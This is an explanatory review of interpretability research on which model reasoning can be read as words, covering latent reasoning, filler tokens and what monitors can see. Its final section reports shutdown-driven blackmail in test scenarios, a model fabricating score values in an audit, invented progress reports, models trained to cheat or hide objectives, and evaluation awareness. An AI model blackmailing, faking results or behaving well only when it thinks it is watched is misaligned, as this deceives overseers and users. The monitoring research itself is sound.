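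A feature can score low even when English has an ordinary word for what it represents. A feature for section headings in academic papers scored 0.3, and its top tokens had nothing to do with headings. The model evidently represents headings in an unreportable format, one that does not make it more likely to say "heading".

Similarly, every character count has a name, but the position on the curve does not normally lead Claude to say it. When Claude is instructed to count silently, number words appear in the readout. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout contained "forty", "thirty" and "fifty", along with 39, 41 and 43. Claude can therefore convert the count into words, though not very precisely. On Opus 4.5, the top-ranked number was correct between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on the wording of the instruction. Dialect behaves like the past tense. Claude continued a passage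 in British spelling with "colour", though the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions in the readout.

Adding angles is a procedure, so neither a new word nor a new format would be enough to describe it. Even if a model had a word for every vector in the sum, such as "ends in 6" and "about 92", a readout would list only the inputs and outputs of each step. The rule that turns two angles into their sum is in the weights, and no activation has to represent it.

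A model can represent the name of a procedure, as Qwen perhaps does when the phrase "what does it mean" appears in its readout before it interprets an ambiguous text. But representing the name doesn't mean the model is performing the procedure, and the name can be wrong. For example, "carrying" names a method of addition that Claude did not use. Researchers have to trace the computation itself to find out which method a model uses.

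Both skills involve more than one of these obstacles. In line breaking, the model holds the count in an unreportable format and compares it with the line width through a twist, which is a procedure. A tool that read out every count would therefore not explain the comparison.

### One fact in two formats

If format determines whether a model can report a fact, a model should be able to represent the same fact in one format it can report from and another it cannot. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found something close to this in Qwen3-32B, an openly available model.

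Researchers gave a language model descriptions of eight characters, each hinting at one of 15 traits, and recorded its activations at the end of each sentence. They then trained a probe to identify the traits of every character described so far. The probe could switch between several linear classifiers, so it could learn a different code for the same trait in different places. After training, it used one classifier for the character being described and another for the previous character. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", for example, the activations on the words about Bob contain both "this character is cool" and "the previous character is tall". The weights of the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.11, so the two codes for "tall" have little in common.

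The model uses the second format for some purposes. Bogdan and Lindsey could change its answer to "Who came after Alice?" by changing the information about the previous character. They could also make it report a conflict between two neighbouring characters by pushing the activations towards a previous character with the opposite trait.

The researchers took a list in which nobody was tall and replaced the activations on Bob's words with those from a list in which Alice, just before him, was tall. When they asked the model directly whether anyone was tall, the change had virtually no effect on its answer. Making the same replacement on Alice's own words pushed the answer towards "yes". The probe could find "tall" in the activations on both Alice's and Bob's words, but the model used only those on Alice's words to answer.

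A simple example shows how this could happen. Let c and p be orthogonal unit vectors, where c is the direction for "this character is tall" and p is the direction for "the previous character is tall". An attention head that selects tall characters takes the inner product of c with the representation at each position. This gives c · c = 1 on Alice's words but c · p = 0 on Bob's, so the head does not select Bob's words. A researcher who knows p can still easily read the trait there.

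In this experiment Alice's own words still described her as something else, so the model might not have used a copy that disagreed with the original. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore looked for sentences that give the model nowhere else to store the information. One was "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by a sentence that swaps the two people and replaces food with drinks. The single word "food" specifies both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who does what, and much larger open models often got it wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence.

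Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best on the difficult sentences. They may have a better way of storing two facts in one place, or they may avoid having to store them together. The test measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

These results come from probes and patching, not from the J-lens, so they do not show that the second format lies outside the J-space. They also show that whether information is "unreportable" depends on the question, since the model cannot use the information about the previous character to say whether anyone is tall but does use it to say who came next.

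An experiment in the workspace paper separates the two formats more directly. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript and asked it to imagine that the code was written in Python. "Python" rose in the J-lens readout, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, stayed close to its baseline. Across four properties, instructions to imagine the property moved such probes by about one standard deviation at most, while genuine examples moved them by at least three. An instruction can therefore change the word in the readout while barely changing the model's other representation of the same property. This is partly unsurprising, since the probes were trained on real examples and probably respond to details of the text that imagining can't alter.

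Facts that a model learned in training can also be hard to elicit, but for a different reason. *Inside-Out* reports that a model can internally rank the right answer above all the wrong ones and still never produce it in 1,000 attempts. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, conclude that the most capable models encode nearly all the tested facts but have trouble recalling many of them. A fact that a model fails to recall may exist only in its weights, with no activation to put into words. The obstacle would then not be an unreportable format, and it is not a missing word either, since the right answer usually has a name.

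How a model stores a fact can depend on the task. For a given fact and task, *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) looked for a small set of weights whose removal makes the model fail on that fact in that task while leaving other facts on the same task mostly intact. It found that a fact does not generally become available for all tasks at the same point in training. If a model can know a fact for one task but not for another, then its failure to state the fact is weak evidence that it does not use the fact in other tasks.

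### Teaching a model a new word

If a representation lacks only a word, one could try to supply it. Hewitt and colleagues tried a version of this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, on examples of answers with some property, such as being short or wrong. After training, the model gave answers with that property when a prompt used the new token to ask for them.

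The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. In one version, they had the model describe the answers before giving one, and wrote the first few words of the description for it. One word that they had trained on incorrect answers started with the embedding of "single", which is unrelated to being wrong. The model described the word's meaning in terms of incorrect answers, even though the training examples had only paired the word with answers and had not defined it.

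Some questions produced useful descriptions for one word but not for another, so the researchers asked the model many questions and had Google's Gemini summarise the replies. This measures how much the model can reveal over many attempts, and a single reply may be much less informative.

These experiments do not establish that the training made a non-verbalizable representation verbalizable. The model learns how to respond when it reads the new word, which is different from tending to say the word whenever the property is present. Someone may understand the word "sonata" and never think of it while listening to one. Short answers and wrong answers also have ordinary English descriptions, so the experiments do not show what happens when a property has no existing word.

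A stricter test would start from a representation known to have no word, such as the loop variable in code that counts down. Researchers could train a model to answer questions about that variable with a new token, then check whether the token appears in the J-lens readout during ordinary coding. If it did, they could swap the token for another and see whether the code changed. If the token appeared only in reply to the question, the model would have learned to translate the information on request, as it does when it counts characters, and the original representation would be as hard to verbalize as before.

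A word that is meaningful to a model may not help a human reader. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt describes "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that a model gives as synonyms for a new word although people see no connection. Some of these synonyms had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had never seen the new word. When a request included one of them, Gemini reduced a recipe to a few clipped phrases, starting with "Dip ladyfingers in coffee." The synonym evidently meant something similar to both models, but a person who found it in a readout would have had no reason to connect it with short answers.

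## When reasoning must be written down, and when it can stay in vectors

A model can do a reasoning step without writing it down only if it has enough layers left to compute it, whether or not the step involves a concept that can be named. When a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers can compute, the model has to feed an intermediate result back into its first layer. An ordinary transformer can do that only by writing a token.

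### Following pointers through four layers

Suppose nine numbered boxes each contain the number of another box:

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains | 6 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

Starting from box 3, the path is 3 → 5 → 2 → 9 → 4 → 1 → 6 → 8 → 7, so eight steps lead to box 7.

Suppose a transformer with four layers receives this list, and each layer can look in one box. At the position where the model has to answer, the first layer looks in box 3 and finds 5. The second layer can look in box 5 only after that. The model has reached box 4 when it runs out of layers.

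If the model can write, it needs only one lookup per pass. It looks in box 3 and writes "5". That token enters at the first layer of the next pass, where the model looks in box 5 and writes "2". After eight tokens it reaches 7. A single layer would be enough to follow a much longer chain this way.

It is tempting to conclude that a model with four layers can never follow more than four pointers silently. But a transformer works on all positions at once, which allows bigger jumps. Suppose the prompt gives the list four times. In the first layer, every entry from the second copy onwards looks up the box it points to in the copy before. The entry for box 3 contains 5, finds 2 in box 5, and now holds the box two steps ahead. In the second layer, entries in the third and fourth copies join two of these double steps, so the entry for box 3 holds 4, which is four steps ahead. In the third layer,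 the fourth copy joins two jumps of four and reaches 7. The last layer brings this to the position of the answer. (The copies are necessary because attention only looks backwards, so an entry can't consult later entries in its own copy.)

With the doubling scheme, each additional layer doubles the length of the chain a model can follow. A model with 96 layers could in principle follow a chain longer than any text, so the number of layers can't by itself explain why a large model fails on a short chain. The model would have to learn the scheme, and training on ordinary text may do little to encourage that. A step can also take many layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping an intermediate result took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 percent of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues find usable J-lens content in the middle layers, from about 38 to 92 percent of the depth.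 If every step took 17 percent, those layers would fit about three steps.

### What the theorems prove

Theorists study what happens when the number of layers stays fixed while the input grows. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) explains that a model's depth limits how many computations it can do one after another unless it writes out intermediate steps. Writing T steps lets it do T computations in sequence.

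Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length n of the input. Together with the results that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys, this gives a rough ladder:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
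| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory of about log n |
| Proportional to n | At least every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check |
| Polynomial in n | At least everything that circuits of polynomial size can compute |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

The third row includes a problem related to the pointer problem: working out the combined effect of a long list of shuffles of five objects. A model can solve it by writing down a number of steps proportional to the length of the list. Researchers widely conjecture, but haven't proved, that no circuit family in TC⁰ can solve it. The claim that such reasoning must be written down therefore rests partly on a well-supported conjecture.

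The theorems don't require the written tokens to be meaningful words. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) defines a transformer as a function that takes a string of symbols from any finite alphabet and returns one symbol. The model appends that symbol to the string and runs again on the longer string, repeating this a set number of times. It accepts the input if the last symbol is 1. The usual proofs have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with a tape, and use the tokens to record the machine's state and tape contents. One token might stand for "state 14, write 0, move left".

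In the pointer example, the model could write "plum" for box 5 and "cello" for box 2, as long as it used the code consistently. It would reach the same answer, but a person couldn't follow the text. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) proposes a practical version, in which a model reasons in discrete tokens that aren't words.

Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that they study what transformers can express, not what they will learn from training. A theorem can guarantee that some setting of the weights solves a problem in n steps without showing that training will produce it.

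### Written reasoning and the J-space

If written reasoning replaces work that a model would otherwise do silently, the model should depend less on its silent representations when it writes. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this with GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They had Claude solve the problems either directly or with written reasoning, and in both cases ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position. Claude did substantially better under ablation when it wrote out its reasoning. They interpret this as Claude writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space.

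This fits the pointer example, because writing breaks a chain into single lookups and leaves the model with fewer intermediate results to hold silently. However, the ablation leaves in place the vectors for the undisturbed model's ten most likely next tokens. These probably include "21" when Claude is about to write 21 as an intermediate result, but the ablation can remove "21" when Claude has to answer directly, because it is then not a likely next token. Some of the advantage of written reasoning may come from this exemption.

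Written reasoning also gives a model more chances to recover from an error. Ablating random directions in both conditions would show how much of the difference is due to this general robustness.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest treating writing and rereading as one way a model uses its workspace. The model can then keep using the workspace for any number of steps, but each return to the first layer must pass through a single token. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activation behind it consists of thousands of numbers.

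### Tokens without content

Li and colleagues note that just telling a model to produce intermediate steps helps, which suggests that the form of written reasoning may matter as much as its content. An extreme test of this idea is to have the model read or write meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, before it answers.

Unlike the written "5" in the pointer example, a filler token such as a dot brings no result back to the first layer, because it is the same whatever the model has computed. Each dot does add a position where the model can work in parallel, much as the extra copies of the list did. Filler tokens therefore make the computation wider but no deeper, and even a polynomial number of them leaves a transformer in TC⁰.

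Extra width can still help. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that irrelevant tokens can strengthen a model's unwritten reasoning, as *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) recounts. Commercial models didn't seem to benefit at first. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that an early experiment found no gain from replacing their written reasoning with full stops.

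Newer models benefit from filler tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt included filler such as counting numbers. Models from before 2024 hadn't improved with filler in such tests. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. The gains level off and then decline as the filler gets longer.

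Greenblatt got a similar improvement by repeating the problem. A second copy lets the model process the start of the problem with access to the end, which the doubling scheme also needed. This may explain the improvement, but it doesn't show that models use such a scheme.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* found that the most effective filler tokens differ between models. The paper does not attribute the gains to extra computation alone, because added tokens also shift the positions of later tokens and change how attention is distributed.

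### How far models get without writing

Users of the prediction market Manifold bet on whether language models would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at his death (92 + 76 = 168) by 2026 without writing any steps. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop* reports that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. A harder task is to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at his death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model has to recall 76 and 6, add them, and then recall that element 82 is lead. With filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time.

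In Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, also from December 2025, Greenblatt tracked progress over time by estimating how long a person would need for problems that a model can solve half the time. Opus 4.5 reached 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times, based on a typical entrant in the AIME, an American maths competition for school students. Greenblatt considers these estimates roughly reasonable but would prefer measurements of real people.

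At that pace, the best models would have reached seven to eight minutes by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 minutes in AISI's tests, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because AISI used different problems and a stronger imagined student.

None of these figures measures the number of reasoning steps a problem needs. A problem can take a person 40 minutes because it needs a long chain of deductions, or because it needs a trick that the person has to search for and the model recalls at once. Only in the first case would the result show that the model fits a long chain into its layers.

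### Feeding vectors back into the model

A written token gets around the limit on depth because it carries a result back to the first layer. A vector could do this too and carry much more information. Several methods build or train models to pass vectors back this way, which is called continuous latent reasoning.

The best-known method is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes how it works. Instead of choosing a token and reading its embedding at the next position, the model uses its final vector itself as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this as

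h_t = F(E(x), e₁, …, e_t), with e_{t+1} = g(h_t).

Here E(x) is the embeddings of the prompt, F is the whole transformer, and h_t is its final vector at the last position. The function g either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to producing words.

An untrained model wouldn't know what to do with such inputs. Coconut therefore starts from a model that reasons in text and replaces the written steps one at a time, as *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) explains. For three steps along the chain of boxes, the training would go like this:

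| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| Start | "5", "2" |
| First replacement | a vector, "2" |
| Second replacement | a vector, a vector |

At every stage, the model has to end with "9". The first vector only has to help it produce the text that follows, and nothing in the training requires that vector to represent box 5. A related method, CODI, trains a model that reasons in vectors to match its own written reasoning.

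One attraction of reasoning in vectors is that a vector might hold several possible next steps at once, so that the model searches all the branches of a problem together. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* found evidence against this kind of search in Coconut and CODI on certain logic tasks. *The Weight of Silence*, which studies chess, raises a more basic doubt in its subtitle, "A Causal Case for Weights Over the Scratchpad." Training with latent steps also changes the weights, and those changes could improve the score even if the model hardly used the vectors.

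Recurrent-depth models, the other main approach, repeat some of their layers before each token. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, has two opening layers, a core of four layers that it can repeat any number of times, and two closing layers. With 16 repetitions, it applies 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers, close to the 64 in Qwen 3.6 27B. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports that more repetitions can improve Huginn's results on some reasoning tests. Huginn reuses its vector at the same position, while Coconut returns its vector at the next one.

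### Accuracy against written reasoning

These methods have had to compete with a strong rival. In July 2026, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, compared several of them on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model that they had first trained on worked solutions. The last column averages eight tests of maths, science and programming:

| Method | What passes between steps | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
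|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | Words | 82.6% | 48.2% | 45.8% |
| Written reasoning with a plan | Words | 83.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% |
| Coconut | Whole vector | 81.8% | 47.1% | 45.0% |
| CODI | Whole vector | 83.1% | 49.2% | 46.5% |
| SIM-Coconut | Whole vector | 84.0% | 50.4% | 47.5% |
| J-CoT without training | J-space coefficients | 84.3% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| J-CoT with training | J-space coefficients | 86.1% | 54.0% | 50.2% |

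Coconut does slightly worse than ordinary written reasoning, while its successor SIM-Coconut does slightly better. Most of the differences are small. On AIME 2024, one of the eight tests, the scores range from 6.7% to 10.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

The researchers ran all the methods themselves, including their own, and limited written reasoning to the same amount of computation as the latent methods. The table therefore shows that vectors can compete with written reasoning on a fairly small model when both use equal computation, but not that they can replace the very long written reasoning that makes the strongest models good at hard problems.

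J-CoT restricts the loop to a verbalizable format. The researchers add eight extra positions after the prompt. At layer 28, they approximate the activation at each of these positions by a combination of J-lens vectors with non-negative coefficients. They keep only the coefficients, use them to build a new vector from layer 12's J-lens vectors, and add it back in at layer 12. Between those layers, the model computes as usual, without this restriction.

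In these tests, this bottleneck did not lower accuracy, which it should have done if the model needed to pass non-verbalizable information from one cycle to the next. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that involve finding a path, accuracy was 79.0% when the model passed words between cycles, 84.0% when it passed whole vectors, and 88.8% when it passed J-space coefficients.

Coefficients on word directions may not form a readable thought. Wu and colleagues don't assume that the labels are complete concepts, and many coefficients together could form a code that the labels don't reveal. An elaborate code is less likely, though, because limiting each position to six coefficients lowered average accuracy on four of the tests only from 53.9% to 53.0%. Accuracy was still 49.5% when the model couldn't read the coefficients at all, which suggests that the loop matters less than the overall scores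 imply.

### Whether the looping vectors decode into words

The evidence on Huginn is mixed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* cites a 2025 study in which Lu and colleagues read Huginn's repeated states with two simple lenses. The lenses gave conflicting readings, and they found little evidence of an interpretable chain of thought.

Wang and Reid then used the J-lens and found readable words at every repetition. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" ranks first by the second or third repetition and stays readable through all sixteen. They had to compute a separate lens for each stretch of the loop, because a lens aimed at one repetition works only about two repetitions back. Someone who used a single lens for the whole loop could wrongly conclude that the reasoning was unreadable.

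However, "Tokyo" is the answer, so being able to read it doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is readable. The question about the boot-shaped country does require an intermediate step, but Huginn failed on it and showed hardly any trace of "Italy". So Huginn hasn't yet shown either a readable chain of reasoning or a successful unreadable one on that kind of question.

Huginn may not be using its repetitions for a long chain of steps. It receives a fresh copy of the encoded prompt at each repetition. Partway through, Wang and Reid swapped this copy for one from a slightly different prompt, and the final answer always changed to match the new prompt, even when only the last four repetitions received it. Four repetitions were evidently enough for these questions, so the earlier ones couldn't have been steps that the answer depended on.

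Ouro, the other looped model, was trained to predict the next token at the end of each of its four loops. Its states at those points are close to words. For 47 + 38, its state already reads as "eighty" at the end of the second loop, but the exact answer settles only in the fourth. Between these points, concepts take another form. A linear map can't convert the representation of "Italy" in the middle of one loop into the one in the middle of the next, although the lens detects "Italy" in both places. Ouro apparently turns its conclusions into something near words at the end of each loop and then unpacks them.

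Feeding vectors back doesn't necessarily make a model's reasoning unreadable, and how readable it is seems to depend a lot on what the training rewards. But the looped models that Wang and Reid tested have about three billion parameters each and struggle with two-hop questions, so a much larger model trained hard to reason in vectors might not keep those vectors near words.

### Why words have a special place

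Human thought includes images, movements and spatial layouts as well as words. Gurnee and colleagues consider why a language model's workspace would be made of words, if it is. It may only appear to be, because the J-lens can only find directions associated with tokens.

Their first explanation is that a token-aligned format suits a model that can only produce tokens. The second is that the model's inputs are mostly words too. A person has to turn sights and sounds into movements, which are a very different kind of thing, but a language model mostly turns words into other words. Using words in the middle may be the most efficient way to connect input to output.

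The looped models offer some evidence that outputs matter. Ouro, Huginn and Qwen all read and write text, but their training applies the output step at different places. Wang and Reid used the logit lens to check how often the top token was the one the model went on to produce. In Ouro, the two matched at 64–71% of positions at the end of a loop, where training had rewarded a match, but at only 1–7% in the middle. In Huginn, whose training applied the output step after varying numbers of repetitions, they matched at 15–25% of positions throughout. In Qwen's middle layers, the rate never exceeded 9%.

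So the states come closest to words where the model is trained to produce words from them. The comparison is confounded, because Huginn also gets its input again at every repetition and the three models differ in size and training. It also covers only the next word, and Qwen has a working J-space in layers where its next word is barely readable. Training a model to produce words from its states may explain how directly those states translate into output, but not why intermediate results that the model doesn't write down take a verbalizable form.

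Models that take images as input but output only text help distinguish between the explanations. If only outputs affect the form of the workspace, such a model should convert images into words, but if inputs affect it too, some of the workspace might stay visual.

Vision-language models can convert image information into a form that is readable as words. *Reading into VLM hallucinations using the Jacobian lens* found that when a model wrongly agrees that an object is in a picture, the objects really present are still readable in its J-space. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reads concepts as words from the part of the model that processes the image, before that information is combined with the text.

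These findings fit the first explanation but can't rule out the second, because a lens that outputs only words will output words whatever else the model represents. A model might also represent the exact shape of a dog in a visual format that its later layers can use just as flexibly, and neither study would have detected it.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* finds that the J-spaces of language and vision models approximately match after one of them is rotated. Rotation preserves the angles between concepts, so the two kinds of model seem to arrange concepts similarly. This could be true even if neither model has a visual component in its workspace.

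If the first explanation is right, models that generate images could develop a visual component in their workspace. No study seems to have tested this directly, since the studies of vision models look at images as inputs. Some image generators produce pictures as a sequence of image tokens, and the J-lens would need little change to work on them. Researchers could compute the direction that makes the model more likely to produce a given image token, as they do for words.

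They would then have to show that the model reasons with these directions. They could ask in words whether the lamp in a described room is to the left of the sofa, then see whether swapping the image directions for "left" and "right" changes the written answer. They would also have to clamp the word directions, to rule out the swap working by changing the word "left". If the swap worked only in models that generate images, that would favour the explanation from outputs. If swapping equivalent visual directions, found without the lens, also changed the answer in a model that takes images as input but doesn't generate them, inputs would matter as well.

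## What monitors can and cannot see

If an overseer can read some of a model's silent reasoning as words, a harmful plan might become visible before the model acts on it. That hope rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Planning something harmful in a new situation takes several conclusions, and the model has to use them flexibly, applying each to whatever the situation calls for.
2. Conclusions that a model uses flexibly pass through verbalizable representations.
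3. A monitor, meaning a person or program that checks the model, can read those representations and recognise the plan.

Gurnee and colleagues claim only that if a model's strategic deliberation passes through the J-space, inspecting the J-space where the model makes its decisions will reveal that deliberation. They decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there.

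### Plans and habits

In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, a model handles a company's email. It reads that an executive is having an affair and will shut the model down that day. To attempt blackmail, the model has to work out that the affair gives it leverage, that the shutdown threatens it, and that it could link the two in a message to the executive.

Longer plans should be easier to detect, because a monitor needs to detect only one revealing conclusion. If each of three conclusions had a 70% chance of being readable, independently of the others, the chance of detecting at least one would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. But these chances are probably not independent. If the model had practised the whole routine, all three conclusions might become unreadable together.

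A lot of misbehaviour also needs no new plan. A model that has learned to cheat on coding tests can cheat again out of habit. Gurnee and colleagues found that automatic processing, which uses information in a fixed, well-practised way, can bypass the J-space, and they acknowledge that misbehaviour might too, if training reinforces it enough. *No Space Like J-Space* compares this to how a human action stops needing attention, and predicts that monitors will pick up traces while the change is still under way. If so, developers should also read the activations of earlier versions, since the misbehaviour may already be automatic by the time the model is released.

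It is also hard to say what counts as a new situation. A scenario written last month may follow a familiar plot if the model was trained on many stories about machines resisting shutdown. Continuing that plot could require the model to draw fewer conclusions than working out a plan would.

The evidence that flexible conclusions pass through verbalizable representations comes mostly from harmless tasks, such as two-step factual questions. To test this premise on a harmful plan, researchers could take a model that attempts blackmail, ablate its representations of "leverage" and "blackmail", and see whether it stops. The private directions that Nanda expects between some pairs of circuits may be an exception to the premise.

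Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that imply a country, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. They then ablated the implied country's vector in the first layers where the J-space is usable. Claude could still name the implied country when asked to, but when asked for a different one, it failed to avoid the implied country about five times as often as before. Avoiding a word therefore seems to depend more on its verbalizable representation than saying the word does. This is mildly encouraging for monitoring, because a model that hides a goal also has to keep track of what not to mention, although avoiding one country's name is much simpler than hiding a goal.

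### Seeing an opportunity and intending to take it

Gurnee and colleagues read Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it processed the blackmail scenario. At the emails about the affair, the readout contained "leverage", "scandal" and the first part of "blackmail". At the shutdown announcement, it contained "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before Claude's turn to reply, it contained "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

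A monitor that looked for words related to blackmail would have raised an alarm, yet Claude did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. A model has to recognise an opportunity for blackmail to turn it down, so the same words could appear in a model that is about to refuse and in one that is about to write the threat. The lens produces only a list of words, so it can't show who intends what.

The readout is more informative when an auditor can compare it with what the model does. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score. The model instead edited the file that held the score. The readout contained "realistic" over the sentence in which the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model meant the false values to look plausible.

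That is a reasonable interpretation, because the model was inventing numbers. The word "manipulation" alone would be weak evidence, since programmers also use "data manipulation" to mean something harmless. The edit already shows that the score is false, and the readout adds some evidence that this was not an innocent mistake.

Readouts can also suggest an explanation that nobody had considered. In another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress. The readout taken midway through the fake results contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it). Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading.

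He expects the J-lens to be most useful as a source of hypotheses at the start of an investigation. He also expects many false positives and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given case, though he says the same of almost every other interpretability method. He looks forward to seeing whether it reveals anything interesting in Anthropic's future model cards, the reports developers publish on tests of new models.

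### Removing the signs of a test

The readouts from the blackmail scenario also contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that Claude had noticed that the situation was staged. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the vectors for 28 tokens of this kind, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", at every position in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each:

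| | Unmodified | With the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude states in its written reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The researchers conclude that Claude behaved well partly because it was aware of being tested. Other causes evidently contributed, because Claude still declined to commit blackmail in 167 of the 180 ablated runs, usually giving the reason that blackmail is wrong.

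Nanda proposes a more mundane explanation. Ablating the vector for a word makes the model less likely to write that word. Once Claude has written that it is being tested, it is likely to act accordingly, so the ablation might have worked only by stopping Claude from writing that. If so, deleting the same words from Claude's output vocabulary might have had a similar effect.

He still thinks the effect is probably real, because Claude never attempted blackmail in the unmodified runs in which it did not mention a test. There were about 52 such runs. About 175 of the ablated runs also had no mention of a test, and if all 13 blackmail attempts came from those, the rate was about 7.4%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs would be 0.926⁵², or about 2%, which supports his view. This calculation treats the runs as independent, although they share six prompts, and assumes that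 the unmodified runs with no mention of a test were otherwise similar to the ablated ones. A stronger test would be to ablate an equal number of unrelated vectors and check whether that also leads to blackmail.

*No Space Like J-Space* raises the opposite possibility, that some recognition of the test is automatic and survived the ablation. In that case the experiment would understate how much Claude's behaviour depends on thinking it is being tested. The 7% is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude would attempt blackmail in a real company. The scenario was still contrived, and the ablation put the model in a state it doesn't normally enter.

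### Models trained to misbehave

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model intends, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained the first model on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. Its misbehaviour spread beyond cheating, and a final round of safety training only partly removed it. Gurnee and colleagues compared versions from each stage on 40 ordinary coding requests. In one, a user wanted a function that checks credit-card numbers, and the researchers made the reply begin with "I". At that word, the readouts of all three altered versions were full of terms such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while an unaltered model's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt". On requests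 that did not involve coding, the lens showed no sign of the misbehaviour in any version.

The deceptive words were already present after training on the invented documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for doing it. The documents may have made the model inclined to cheat, or they may just have left their subject matter in its activations, as Nanda suspects often happens when researchers train a model on a narrow topic.

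Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the programs that score its answers during training have certain biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. The model catered to these biases and hid that it was doing so. When it began to reply, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" These words never appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens did not find them in the trained one.

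Nanda is very impressed by this result because many researchers had originally needed some time to find the hidden objective. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to look for, and most of the other words in the list were ordinary, such as "chat" and "assistant". In a harder test, auditors would get readouts from many models and have to identify which one has a hidden objective and what that objective is.

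### How often an alarm is right

For a more systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues used the readout to score evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The score is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for a hundred unrelated words.

The score was checked against natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. In audits of Opus 4.6, the autoencoder method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. On those positions and 594 others, the score had an AUC of 0.853, meaning that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

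The score also fell on all eleven sets of test prompts when the researchers rewrote them to look more like real use, though three of the drops could have been chance. It was less good at separating tests from real use, since only ten of sixteen evaluations scored above ordinary conversations with Claude. The choice of words may be partly to blame, because "fictional" also tends to appear when Claude plays a character, whether or not anyone is testing it.

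The AUC of 0.853 shows only that the score agrees with an autoencoder's reading of the activations, and both methods could make the same mistakes. A readout that predicted the model's behavior would be more useful to an overseer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a more direct test of this kind, on a model built to show awareness of tests without stating it. The test takes the probability that the J-lens gives to groups of words, including the list from Anthropic's paper, at 11 points across the input, the reasoning and the output, and measures how well that probability predicts what the model does.

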